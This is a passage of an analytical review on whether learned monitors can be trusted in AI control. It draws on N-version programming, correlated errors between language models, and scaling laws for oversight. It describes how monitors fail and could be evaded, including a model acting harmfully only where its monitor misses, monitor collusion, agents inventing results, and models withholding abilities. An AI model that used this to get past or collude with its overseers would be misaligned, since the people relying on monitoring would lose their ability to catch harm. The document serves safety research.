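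A neural network makes the switching decision in the design of Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. The networks have between about 530,000 and 2.1 million adjustable parameters, far too many to read. The safety argument rests on the training goal. Suppose the program earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step, rewards lose value by a factor $\gamma$ with each step, and the system has $n$ possible states. Miller and colleagues set the penalty for an unsafe state at

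$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{\,n}(1-\gamma)} .$$

Miller and colleagues prove that if any safe switching rule exists, the rule with the highest total reward is safe. In most of their experiments, the maximum reward was 1, $\gamma$ was 0.995, and they used 400, the maximum number of steps in a run, in place of $n$. The penalty then comes to about −1,485. At step 400, the discounted penalty is still 200, enough to cancel the most that a program could ever earn, $1/(1-\gamma)=200$.

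The theorem covers the best possible rule, but training may not find it. In two of the five scenarios, a standard method used the unverified controller more than the learned rule did, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that training had found a safe rule but not the best one. In another scenario, they had to double the width of the network's layers to get a safe rule at all, though the theorem applied equally to the smaller network. The evidence for the trained networks' safety is that none failed in 100 random trials per scenario, which rules out failure rates above about 3%.

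Both hand-designed rules in the comparison were also unsafe in some runs, letting a following vehicle get too close, which the learned rule did not do. A guard built without machine learning can therefore still be wrong, but engineers can find such mistakes by analysis. Miller and colleagues, for instance, use a three-state example to show how one popular kind of hand-designed rule can fail. Nobody can analyse a transcript-reading language model this way, or reduce its judgement to a weighted sum of a few measurements, so the developer of a trusted monitor has to argue from its reliability.

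### Monitoring the monitor

If people cannot verify a monitor, they might have another model check its verdicts. But the second model is also learned, so it too needs evidence that it is reliable, as would a third. Each model may catch some of the errors of the one it checks, but trust in the last one still depends on a measured error rate. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) calls this "the recursive problem of governing the governor".

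Model judges have well-known weaknesses in this role. Li and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to score their own output higher. Xu had two leading models review an early version of the leak benchmark, and both approved it. A basic statistical test then found a bias that invalidated three of the findings. The test worked because it used a fixed definition of bias and did not depend on anyone's impression of the benchmark.

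In Marín and Chaudhary's design, every stage can add restrictions but cannot lift those from an earlier stage, so a faulty new stage never lets through an action that the others would have blocked. The drawback is more false alarms, since five stages that each wrongly block 1% of harmless actions could together block up to 5%. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested the design experimentally.

Every design has to stop the regress somewhere:

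| Design | Learned part | Where the regress stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Sensor | Conventional guards | Unsafe behaviour that the guards' limits do not cover |
| Lazarus and colleagues | Switching rule | Weights that engineers can read | A poor choice of what to measure |
| Miller and colleagues | Switching rule | A theorem about the best rule, plus trials | Training that finds a worse rule |
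| Pandey and colleagues | Planner and the model that revises it | A checker with fixed rules, such as a maximum number of servers | A bad plan that breaks no rule |
| Marín and Chaudhary | Profiles of normal behaviour and some thresholds | Stages that can only add restrictions | A harmful action that every stage allows |

Developers of trusted monitors mostly rely on people to end the regress of monitors checking monitors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that human reviewers check flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. It also warns that reviewers who see only rare anomalies may forget what normal behaviour looks like, a problem Bainbridge described in industrial control rooms in 1983. Nobody has measured this effect in the oversight of software agents, but reviewing unflagged cases should help prevent it.

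Sampling is a weak way to find misses when harm is rare. In the example with a million actions, the monitor leaves about 990,000 unflagged and misses, on average, one harmful action in every two million actions. Suppose reviewers carefully read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions and find nothing wrong. They can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the unflagged actions are harmful, but that still allows for as many as 990 harmful actions.

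## Do a monitor and a monitored model fail independently?

A developer who cannot show by testing that a monitor almost never misses harmful actions may still hope to show that undetected harm is rare, by multiplying the monitor's miss rate by the rate at which the model acts harmfully. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one task out of 1,000, and its monitor missed one in 100 of the harmful actions that testers planted. Their product suggests that a harmful action will get past the monitor in only one task out of 100,000.

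If $A$ is the event that the model acts harmfully and $B$ the event that the monitor lets the action pass, the correct rule is

$$\Pr[A \text{ and } B]=\Pr[A]\times\Pr[B\mid A].$$

The second factor is the monitor's miss rate on the harmful actions that this model takes. Its miss rate on planted actions may be different, because the model and the monitor may misjudge the same situations. If a model deletes a customer's files because an ambiguous instruction seemed to allow it, a monitor may well interpret the instruction the same way and not flag the deletion. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams each write their own version of the same program.

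### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only once in a million. Airbus used a pair of programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

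Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

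Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so the expected overlap by chance was less than one input.

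About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds. More than one programmer checked only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification for these mistakes.

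Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that students had written poor programs by a casual process. Knight and Leveson replied that the average failure rate was 0.0007, lower than in any UCLA experiment with published rates. The critics also said that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that these tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, and that the programmers had done their own testing first. They agreed that their procedures would not be enough for software on which lives depend.

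The critics also said that their own experiments found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. A group led by NASA tested independence on 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected it.

Another objection is that two versions that fail on the same input may give different wrong answers, so the voter can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has failed too, which is true of a program that must keep an aircraft flying. The objection has more force for monitors than for voting, because a disagreement between a monitor and a model can stop the action, and stopping is often safe.

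The experiment covered one small program. Groups of three versions failed at an average rate of 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for single versions. Knight and Leveson concluded that a calculation based on independence may overestimate the reliability gained from N-version programming, but they never claimed that the method was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most widespread mistake was calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in agents from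 several companies.

Voting helped here too, cutting average failures from 387 per million for single versions to 131 for groups of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419, because two members usually outvoted a mistake that the third made alone. Voting could not correct a mistake that two members shared.

### Hard cases and the covariance

The theory behind these results starts from the idea that cases differ in difficulty. For each case $x$, let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that a component developed in the way $A$ was developed would fail on it, and define $\theta_B(x)$ likewise. Averaged over all cases, these give the failure rates $p_A$ and $p_B$. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that

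$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]=p_A\,p_B+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and each component fails on half of the hard cases and none of the others. Each component then fails 5% of the time, and the product of the two rates is 0.25%. But both fail on $0.5\times 0.5=25\%$ of hard cases, so the true joint failure rate is $10\%\times 25\%=2.5\%$, ten times the product. The covariance accounts for the other 2.25 percentage points.

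The components in this example do not influence each other. Even on a particular hard case, one is no more likely to fail because the other has. A failure by the first is just a sign that the case is probably hard. If the first component is a model and the second is its monitor, a developer who tested the monitor on ordinary cases would find it 95% accurate, yet it would miss half of the model's mistakes.

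The same two failure rates of 5% are compatible with very different results:

| How the failures fall | Product | Covariance | Both fail | Share of the first component's failures that the second misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same cases | 0.25% | −0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Independently | 0.25% | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| On half of the same hard 10% | 0.25% | 2.25% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Always on the same cases | 0.25% | 4.75% | 5% | 100% |

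The top row shows why engineers still pursue diversity. If they can find two methods with different weak points, the two may fail together less often than independent methods would. But Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that the covariance is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

### A channel that may contain no fault

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities, but only when the second component could plausibly have no design faults. Their work grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two channels can shut the reactor down. The first has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody would claim that it has no faults. It was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second uses simple hard-wired circuits, so engineers could plausibly claim that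 its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect" and assign a probability to that claim being true.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the first channel fails on a given demand, and $q_B$ the probability that the second is imperfect.

1. The system is safe if the first channel works or the second is perfect. It can fail only if the first channel fails and the second is imperfect.
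2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect second channel would fail, so assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the first one does.
3. Whether the second channel contains a fault was settled when engineers built it. That fact is the same for every demand, so it carries no information about whether the first channel will fail on this one.

It follows that

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]\le p_A\times q_B .$$

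If the first channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the second has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Hard cases no longer affect this limit, because a channel without faults handles them too.

The third step takes both probabilities as known, but assessors have to estimate them. If the first channel fails in testing, they might doubt whether anyone understood the requirements, and so trust the second channel less too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for causes of failure common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. If $C$ is one in 100,000, the figure in the example doubles to about two in 100,000. They consider values of $q_B$ between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a simple channel with a formal proof, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

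A claim of perfection does not survive a single failure. If testing reveals one, engineers have to replace the channel. A learned monitor would fail this condition immediately, since any monitor with a measured miss rate above zero has already let something through. Even after a flawless test, nobody could seriously argue that a language model will judge every possible transcript correctly. Its $q_B$ is therefore practically 1, and the bound becomes

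$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]\le p_A\times 1=p_A ,$$

which is the monitored model's own failure rate. All that remains of the guarantee is that harm will not get past the monitor more often than the model attempts it.

The monitor may still be very useful. The bound is weak because the second step treats an imperfect monitor as one that misses everything, when a real one catches some failures. But a developer who wants to count those catches has to measure the monitor's miss rate on the model's own failures, and that rate again depends on the covariance.

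Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the condition slightly. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure rate is below some tiny number $\varepsilon$. If $q_B$ is now the probability that the second channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]\le \varepsilon\,(1-q_B)+p_A\,q_B .$$

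They suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ so that the channel would probably never fail in its working life. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in 50 years, an $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000 gives 99% confidence of no failure. A monitor that faced only 100 harmful actions in its lifetime would need the same $\varepsilon$, so it would have to pass about 30,000 independent tests without a miss.

### Monitors that act needlessly

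A protective channel can also shut down a reactor that was running safely. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such errors, and to designs in which one component does all the work and a monitor can only raise an alarm. Leaving out causes that the two components share, they find that

$$\text{risk per hour}\ \le\ c_1\, f_A\, q_1 + c_2\, f_B\, q_2 .$$

In the first term, $f_A$ is the rate at which the working component fails, $q_1$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting these failures, and $c_1$ is the cost of an undetected failure. In the second term, $q_2$ is the probability that the monitor can raise needless alarms, $f_B$ is the rate at which it would then do so, and $c_2$ is the cost of each needless alarm.

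A reliable working component makes the first term small, so even a modest value of $q_1$, such as one in 1,000, helps a lot. The component's reliability does not reduce the second term, because needless alarms come from the monitor alone. Where such an alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that $q_2$ may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing has shown that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

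American Airlines Flight 903 had a monitor of this dangerous kind. In May 1997, the pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls while the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate its designers had considered physically implausible. The monitor treated the readings as a sign that a data connection had failed and automatically reset it, and the pilots' main displays temporarily went blank. The monitor had followed its specification, but the specified rule was a poor guide to whether the connection had failed, so a proof that the monitor was free of faults would not have helped.

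Designers who try to avoid needless alarms can also weaken the monitor. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005, two engines ran out of fuel although there was plenty in other tanks. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. The main computers were faulty, but one still counted as healthy, so the crew got no warning from the separate device.

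For a learned monitor, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are both practically 1. The first term is then as large as it would be without a monitor, and the second is added to it. On this very cautious estimate, adding the monitor only increases the risk. A developer who believes otherwise needs measurements to show it.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them.

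A weakness of this measure is that even unrelated models might converge on the same wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. This hardly matters for oversight, since a monitor that gives the same wrong answer as the model will pass it, whatever the reason they agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The basic idea is to compare observed agreement with the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

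$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{expected}}}{1-c_{\text{expected}}} .$$

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they match on 91%, then $\kappa=(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.5$. Goel and colleagues refine $\kappa$ by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models give each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with capability, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

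Both studies also had models judge other models' answers, which is closer to what a monitor does. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers corrected for those models' accuracy.

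One common remedy is to use a panel of judges and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel contains about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

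independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. However many judges with the same correlation joined the panel, it could never be worth more than $1/\rho\approx 2.6$.

When all nine panel members agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. The difficulty of the items accounted for only 7% of the shortfall. However, the correct answers here are majority opinions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

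*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same effect on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Developers often run checks in sequence instead of taking a vote. A classifier that uses little compute goes first, and a language model then judges the uncertain cases. The language model can correct the classifier's errors only where it doesn't make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing three language models with two classifiers that output only probabilities, on 5,003 judgements such as whether an essay meets a criterion. When one of the classifiers was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were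 independent.

Using the two kinds of judge in sequence saved a lot of money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the other kind, but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. More expensive models made the same errors. Both kinds of judge were also stricter than the human raters on most of the rating scales, so part of their apparent shared error may be a shared standard missing from the instructions.

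### Does a different provider help?

A developer might hope to avoid shared mistakes by taking the monitor from another company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls this weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping text, build on common base models and test on the same benchmarks. The measurements disagree about how much it helps:

| Source | Task | Error correlation, same family or provider | Error correlation, different family or provider |
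|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | Checking product data for online shops | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) | Reasoning problems | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Choosing the better of two responses, leading models only | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The differences may come partly from the task. Hossain and colleagues also tested five smaller open models, each with two kinds of instructions. Judges from the same family made more similar errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but less similar errors on another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three providers forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

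*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a case in which an auditor from a different model family shared as many errors with the original judge as one from the same family. Combining a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with one that decided readily helped more, although only six arrangements were tried. The company that made a model is at best a rough guide to which errors it will share, so a developer would do better to measure how often the two models make the same errors on the kind of work the monitor will check.

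The studies also disagree about whether stronger models share more of their errors. Kim, Goel and Hossain and their colleagues all find that they do, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, find the opposite for programming. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 problems, and the stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests, perhaps because they avoided the simple mistakes weaker models share. Even so, a vote among five programs gave only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and 24% if one model had written all five. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a second opinion would also be most valuable.

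For AI control, the most relevant comparison is between a strong model and a weaker one. When Hossain and colleagues paired leading models with small open ones, the errors had a correlation of only 0.07. That seems to favour a weak trusted monitor, but the small models were wrong far more often. The averages from that study allow a rough calculation of what happens when a second judge checks a leading model's choices:

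| Second judge | Wrong overall | Repeats the first judge's errors | Disputes the first judge's correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 11% | 50% | 6% |
| A small open model | 34% | 43% | 33% |

If the leading model's errors were independent of the first judge's, it would repeat only 11% of them. Because the errors are correlated, it repeats 50%, which removes most of the benefit of its higher accuracy. The small model catches slightly more of the first judge's errors, 57% against 50%, but only by disputing a third of all correct choices. With a stricter limit on false alarms, it would catch fewer errors.

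These figures concern choices between two written responses. None of the studies paired a monitor with a working agent. In that setting, the monitor reads actions it did not have to choose and may detect a mistake that it would have made in the agent's place.

### Shared mistakes and collusion

Two models can share most of their errors without being inclined to collude. In collusion, the monitor would recognise a harmful action and deliberately let it pass. Goel and colleagues mention that similarity between models might matter for both shared errors and collusion, but their experiments, like the others, measured only errors. Models whose errors are unrelated on every benchmark could still collude.

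Evidence that a monitor is loyal therefore does not show that it has different weak points from the model it monitors, or vice versa.

Even with an honest monitor, a model that acted harmfully only where the monitor would miss would produce the last row of the covariance table, where the two always fail together. The possibly-perfect argument would lose its third step as well, because whether the monitor contains a fault would now affect what the model does. What survives is the plain fact that harm can get through only if the monitor is imperfect, so

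$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]\le q_B .$$

In the earlier example, the bound rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100. This is still useful for a simple, verified gate because the bound holds even if the model tries to cause harm at every opportunity. But $q_B$ is practically 1 for a learned monitor, which makes the bound uninformative.

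## What happens when the monitored model is more capable than its monitor?

Sha's check that a list is sorted is equally reliable however skilled the programmer who wrote the sorting program, because an unsorted list always fails it. A capability gap becomes a problem when judging an action takes nearly as much skill as producing it. For example, to tell whether a change to a large program hides a flaw, a reviewer may have to understand the program about as well as whoever wrote the change.

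Much of what developers want trusted monitors to judge lies in between. Research on scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger system, has tried to measure how quickly supervision gets worse as the capability gap between them grows.

### Separate ratings for overseeing and evading

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to get past it. They had up to 14 language models play both roles against each other. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, because a model can be good at one and poor at the other. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which an overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

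$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}} .$$

An overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. It wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 9% when its rating is 400 points lower, and 1% when its rating is 800 points lower.

Both ratings depend on a model's general ability $g$, for which Engels and colleagues used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They assume a curve with three parts:

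$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play the game, so a small improvement makes no difference. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points to the rating. Above $g_2$, the model already plays as well as the game allows. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is far more intelligent. The checker's job in sorting is similar, since a few lines of code already do it perfectly.

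Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a counting game with a known perfect strategy. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with ability, and levelled off once models had found the strategy. The next four games resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | Overseer | Opponent | Who gains from more general ability | Success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
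| Debate | A judge | Two debaters with opposite answers | Judges only | 51.7% |
| Hidden role | Five players looking for an impostor | The impostor | Both, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Code review | A reviewer | A programmer who hides a flaw | Both, opponents more | 10.0% |
| Role-play | An AI company's monitor | The company's AI | Mostly monitors | 9.4% |

The 51.7% figure for debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A player who acted at random would almost never win the other three games, so debate's higher figure doesn't show that it is much safer. In the role-play, the opponents' ratings hardly depended on their ability, so the monitors lost mainly because they were weak, and would have done about as badly against weak opponents.

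All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, and Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines to reach a gap of 400. In the code reviews they ran, even the strongest programmers got past the weakest reviewers at most slightly more than half the time. More capable programmers did better mostly because more of their flaws worked. Among flaws that worked, the programmer's ability made no difference to whether the reviewer noticed them.

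Engels and colleagues point out several other limits. The games are simplified, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. The opponents were instructed to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do it better. An AI that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect what people like in an answer. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the method is likely to be more useful now than the percentages.

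### Nested oversight

If the capability gap is too wide for one overseer, a developer could divide it into steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the target model. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, because a model that wrongly passes oversight becomes the next overseer.

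Take a target model 800 points above the trusted model in general ability. Assume that both kinds of rating rise by one point for each point of general ability, and that overseers have a home advantage of 400 points, meaning that a model's rating as an overseer is 400 points higher than its rating as an opponent. In each of $n$ equal steps, the opponent is then $800/n$ points more able than the overseer, and the probability that all the steps succeed is

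$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(800/n-400)/400}\right)^{-n} .$$

Without the home advantage, the 400 that is subtracted in the exponent becomes zero.

| Steps | Gap per step | Each step succeeds, with home advantage | All succeed, with home advantage | Each step succeeds, without it | All succeed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% | 24% | 0.3% |
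| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% | 36% | 0.03% |

When the overseer has a 400-point home advantage, four steps work best. Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but even against an equally able opponent, the overseer wins only 91% of the time, so each added step is another chance to fail. Beyond four steps, this added risk outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

Without a home advantage, every extra step makes things worse. The reason is visible when the formula is multiplied out:

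$$\left(1+10^{2/n}\right)^n = 1+(\text{positive terms})+10^2 \;\ge\; 101 .$$

The success probability is one divided by this quantity, so it is at most 1/101, which a single step already achieves. Nesting can therefore only let an advantage the overseer already has take effect over shorter distances, and cannot create a new one.

A success rate of 33% is also far too low to rely on. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one accident with core damage in 10,000 years of operation. By the same formula, nested oversight across a gap of 800 points would succeed about 99% of the time if the home advantage were 1,200 points, meaning that the overseer would beat an equally able opponent 999 times in 1,000. None of the four games gave the overseer that large an advantage, which would require a near-perfect check.

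Repeating nested oversight lowers the odds of staying in control further. If each round had a 10% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, the chance of staying in control would fall below half after seven rounds. This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, but Engels and colleagues note that errors in one step could make errors in the next more or less likely. They measured only single steps. Catching an opponent in one of these games also doesn't show that the opponent's successor can be trusted as an overseer.

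### Weak judges and strong critics

In earlier research on weak supervision, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models were sometimes more accurate than the labels. This weak-to-strong training gave some hope that a supervisor need not be as capable as the model it trains. However, it aims to bring out abilities that a strong model already has, and a developer who uses AI control has to allow for a model that deliberately withholds them.

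In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, strong models argue against each other to help a weak judge. A 2024 study by Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see a text that the debaters had read. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains the same year in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Some of the gains in the Khan study may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked, rather than from better checking.

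In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges who could see the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for it. In one condition, the judge heard only that argument. In the other, a strong critic also said whether it agreed and why. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approved everything would do badly.

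| Task | Strong model (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain from adding a critic, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
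| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions but remained significant. Where critics helped, they mainly reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, where judges did much less checking of their own once a critic was present and treated its opinion as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues regard the link between these conditions and success as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings and used only tasks that a program can grade.

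A weak model can also be the critic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that strong models improved when weak ones criticised their answers, and that criticism was easier for the weak models to provide than labels or verdicts. However, the strong model has to make good use of the criticism, which is reasonable to expect of a cooperative student but not safe to assume in AI control.

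Without such help, judges tend to do worse as the models they judge get larger. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used four models from one family, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as both agents and judges. The judges had to recognise agents that invented results when they could not complete a task. They were right about 78–85% of the time when the agent was the smallest model, but only 62–71% when it was the largest. Half of the runs were deceptive, so guessing would have scored 50%.

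Zhou and colleagues got much better results when the judge only extracted simple facts from the record and a program for checking logic decided whether those facts satisfied the rules. In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March, although the flight arrives on the 16th. A model that reads the whole record might miss this error, but the program will catch it if the extracted dates are correct. With this method, accuracy stayed at 91–96% for every size of agent, and even the smallest judge was right about the largest agent more than 90% of the time.

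This resembles Sha's principle, since a simple exact check handles the step that a skilled opponent could otherwise exploit. But a language model still has to turn the user's wishes into rules and find the facts, and most of the remaining errors arose in those two steps. On two other benchmarks, covering unsafe behaviour and users' detailed requirements, the method scored between 64% and 84%, even with a much stronger judge. A vote among three leading models determined the correct answers, so these scores measure agreement with those models.

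METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment closer to actual monitoring, in which a monitor had to detect whether an agent was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. The relative strength of the two models affected the monitor's accuracy.

### The temptation to defer

The judges that stopped checking once a critic spoke behaved much like people working with a machine they believe is smarter than them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this behaviour in human overseers. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told them it was usually, but not always, correct. Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers, a standard way to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing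 beliefs.

The arguments gave no overall advantage, but they improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

In the first study, someone who always agreed with the model would have been right 75% of the time without catching any errors. If the model were right 99% of the time, that person would be too, still without catching any. Overall accuracy therefore becomes a worse measure of oversight as models improve, and people have more reason to defer. A fairer measure is how often overseers notice wrong answers.

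Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more optimistic 2022 experiment, in which people who talked to a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't, which works only as long as people know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues also cite an analysis of 106 studies, which found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

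### How fast does a fixed monitor fall behind?

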